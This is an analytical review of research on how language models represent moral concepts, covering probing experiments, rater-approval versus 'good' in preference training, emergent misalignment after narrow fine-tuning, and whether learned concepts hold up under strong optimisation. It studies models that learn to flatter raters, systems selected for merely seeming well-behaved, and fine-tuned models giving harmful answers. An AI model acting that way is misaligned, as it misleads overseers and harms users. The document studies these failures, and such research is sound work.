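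Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers on three small open models to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The six classifiers, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, were almost always right at their best layers. In the smallest model, the average cosine between their directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic. The model therefore distinguishes the moral concerns but also represents something they share, which could be morality or just strong emotion. This pattern appeared within the first 5,000 steps of training.

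Moral foundations theory groups care, fairness and liberty together, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups, but six directions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual standard of significance. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, perhaps because people write about both in terms of protecting something vulnerable. Under efficient coding, we would expect the groups to follow patterns in the text rather than a psychological theory. But Reblitz-Richardson did not calculate the pairing from word statistics in advance, whereas Karkada and colleagues did so for the circle of months.

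When Reblitz-Richardson grouped one model's activations for the moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the six concerns, scoring 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The concerns are therefore not among the strongest patterns in the activations, and a forecaster who kept only the largest principal components could easily have missed them.

This also makes the concepts harder to find. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written independently. The new direction for each concern had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the old one, so the two were nearly at right angles. The "care direction" a researcher finds in a model therefore depends heavily on the sentences used to find it, although the agreement was above chance and 30 scenarios give a noisy estimate. "Human values" would be harder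 to find than care because, as Wentworth admits, nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

### Common words and hard cases

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency threshold for a concept to have a feature was about 80 mentions per billion tokens with the largest dictionary. Common moral words such as "harm", "fair" and "cruel" are surely far above that, so they should have features.

Hard cases often depend on much rarer distinctions. Suppose that, per billion tokens, text discusses promises 20,000 times. In 200 of these discussions the promise was made under pressure, and in 2 of those 200 a third person will also suffer if it is broken. Under the frequency rule, promises and promises made under pressure would each have a feature, but the case with the third person would not. Few next-word predictions depend on that case, so a text predictor gains little from representing it separately.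 Yet someone relying on the system for moral advice could need this distinction.

The model might still handle the rare case by combining common features. Reblitz-Richardson tested a similar idea with 300 dilemmas that each set two moral concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. If the model represented a dilemma just by adding its two concerns, the direction for that type of dilemma would lie in the plane spanned by the two concerns' directions. Only about 12 per cent of the direction's variance lay in that plane, compared with 4 per cent for the planes of unrelated concerns.

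Reblitz-Richardson takes the rest as evidence that the model represents the conflict itself, but much of it could reflect differences in writing style, because the dilemmas were short stories and the original sentences were plain statements. The experiment shows that models reuse their common moral concepts in dilemmas to some extent, but not whether they can draw the distinctions that decide a dilemma.

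### What raters approve of

Developers train assistants partly on human judgments of which answers are better. These judgments are evidence about what is good, but better evidence about what raters approve of. If a system already represents both concepts, training may lead it to act on what raters approve of instead of what is good.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, choosing the better answer 90 per cent of the time and the more flattering one otherwise. A system using the concept "good" predicts 90 per cent of their choices, and correcting its mistakes takes 0.47 bits per choice. A system with a perfect model of the raters needs no corrections, but suppose that model takes 10,000 more bits to describe than "good" does. If training favours the shortest combined description of rule and data, as Marty and colleagues suggest, it will favour the model of the raters after about 21,000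 choices.

Random errors by the raters delay this change. If they also reverse 30 per cent of their choices at random, "good" predicts 66 per cent of the choices and the model of the raters predicts 70 per cent, and the change comes after about 230,000 choices. Wentworth's hopeful scenario in *Alignment By Default* depends on this kind of noise, because the data must be good enough to direct the system to its existing concept of human values but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them.

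Wentworth warned that such a window might not exist. One reason to agree is that text contains a great deal about what people approve of, so a language model probably already has that concept. If "what raters approve of" took only 100 more bits to describe than "good", efficient coding would favor it after about 2,300 of the noisy choices. The theory therefore supports rater approval at least as strongly as the concept we want. Conklin and colleagues' measure of preference information cannot distinguish the two either, because it is based on which answers raters preferred.

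Even if a system had a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that training of this kind would make the system act on it. He gave the whole path about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail because developers would try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. That process selects for the rival concept, looking good to the developers.

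### A general trait from narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* provides some evidence about what models do with their moral concepts. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues got the same effect more cleanly with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Because each training set covered only one subject, a model could in principle have learned to be harmful on that subject alone.

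*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of both efficiency and stability. This helps to explain why models don't learn the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule while training one model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour outside financial advice at an equal or lower training error.

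A toy example of my own shows how a general change can be smaller than a narrow one. Suppose every training prompt has two features, "asks for advice" and "about medicine", and the model must learn weights on them that add up to 1 to make its answers harmful. Putting all the weight on medicine gives a sum of squared weights of 1. Splitting it equally gives 0.5, so the more general change is smaller. With the equal split, the model will be half as harmful on requests for financial advice as on the training prompts, and no more harmful than before on requests for a translation.

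*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect spreads unevenly in roughly this way. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The retrained model's answers tended to be less harmful for prompts that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This figure probably overstates the relation for single prompts, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect on average.

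In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful data developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues later found that this holds for only some datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more harmful. There seems to be no single representation of harm that all such training changes.

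The direction may represent something closer to "what people disapprove of" than to "what is harmful". Li and colleagues also trained a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. People don't regard bad taste in music as harmful, but most people would dislike both kinds of answer.

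Some of the effect may not involve a moral concept either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, so part of the effect may come from retraining eroding earlier safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results can depend on details as superficial as the length of the training answers, and finds little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

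These experiments show more clearly the difference between representing a value and pursuing it. Fairly little further training made the models act against values they had previously seemed to follow, though they could probably still recognise harmful advice. If general traits are easy to learn, the effects of training on good conduct might also extend beyond the training examples. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that these effects would extend least to situations unlike the training data.

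### Would the concept survive strong optimisation?

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what could go wrong if a powerful system pursues goals defined by concepts alien to ours. A system with the goal of keeping humans around might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to maintain but still counts as "human" by its own definition. Wentworth thinks that if a system's concepts were this alien, almost every technical approach to alignment would fail, including training the system to follow instructions. The same approaches remain possible if natural abstraction mostly works. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien the concepts will be.

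The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the dispute to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024. It says the model led some people to believe that training had found a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, it would be safer to hand important decisions to such systems, and redirecting them towards narrower goals could even do harm. If the concept is merely convergent, it may agree with ours in very many cases and still fail once important decisions depend on it. More reinforcement learning would then be dangerous, because it adds pressure to find the cases where the concepts differ. The essay leaves open which is true.

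The main evidence for the pessimistic side comes from image classifiers, which a defender of natural abstractions can dismiss as too narrow. Besides the apple misclassified as a toaster, the essay mentions that the classifier's concept of an apple also diverges from the human one when someone optimises an image to be as apple-like as possible. A strong enough search can therefore produce the divergence without an adversary.

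One reader of the essay argued that "good" is a convergent concept for intelligent social primates but might not be for intelligent insects. Language models learn from text written by humans, so they could acquire the concept without the instincts behind it. Another reader pointed out that people have a concept of complete altruism without being complete altruists.

How much a mismatch matters depends on the kind of search. If a system's ratings of possible actions have a correlation of 0.9 with ours, and both follow a bell curve, the action it rates highest out of a million ordinary ones would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by its ratings and about 4.4 by ours. Searching hard among ordinary actions therefore does little damage. The calculation stops applying when the system can construct actions unlike those on which the correlation was measured, as an attacker does by altering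 the pixels of an image.

This may be why the stakes depend on how capable the system is. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that the worry about alien motives has "real force", but treats it as less serious than Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. Such systems could help with safety research while still choosing mostly among options that people can recognise and check.
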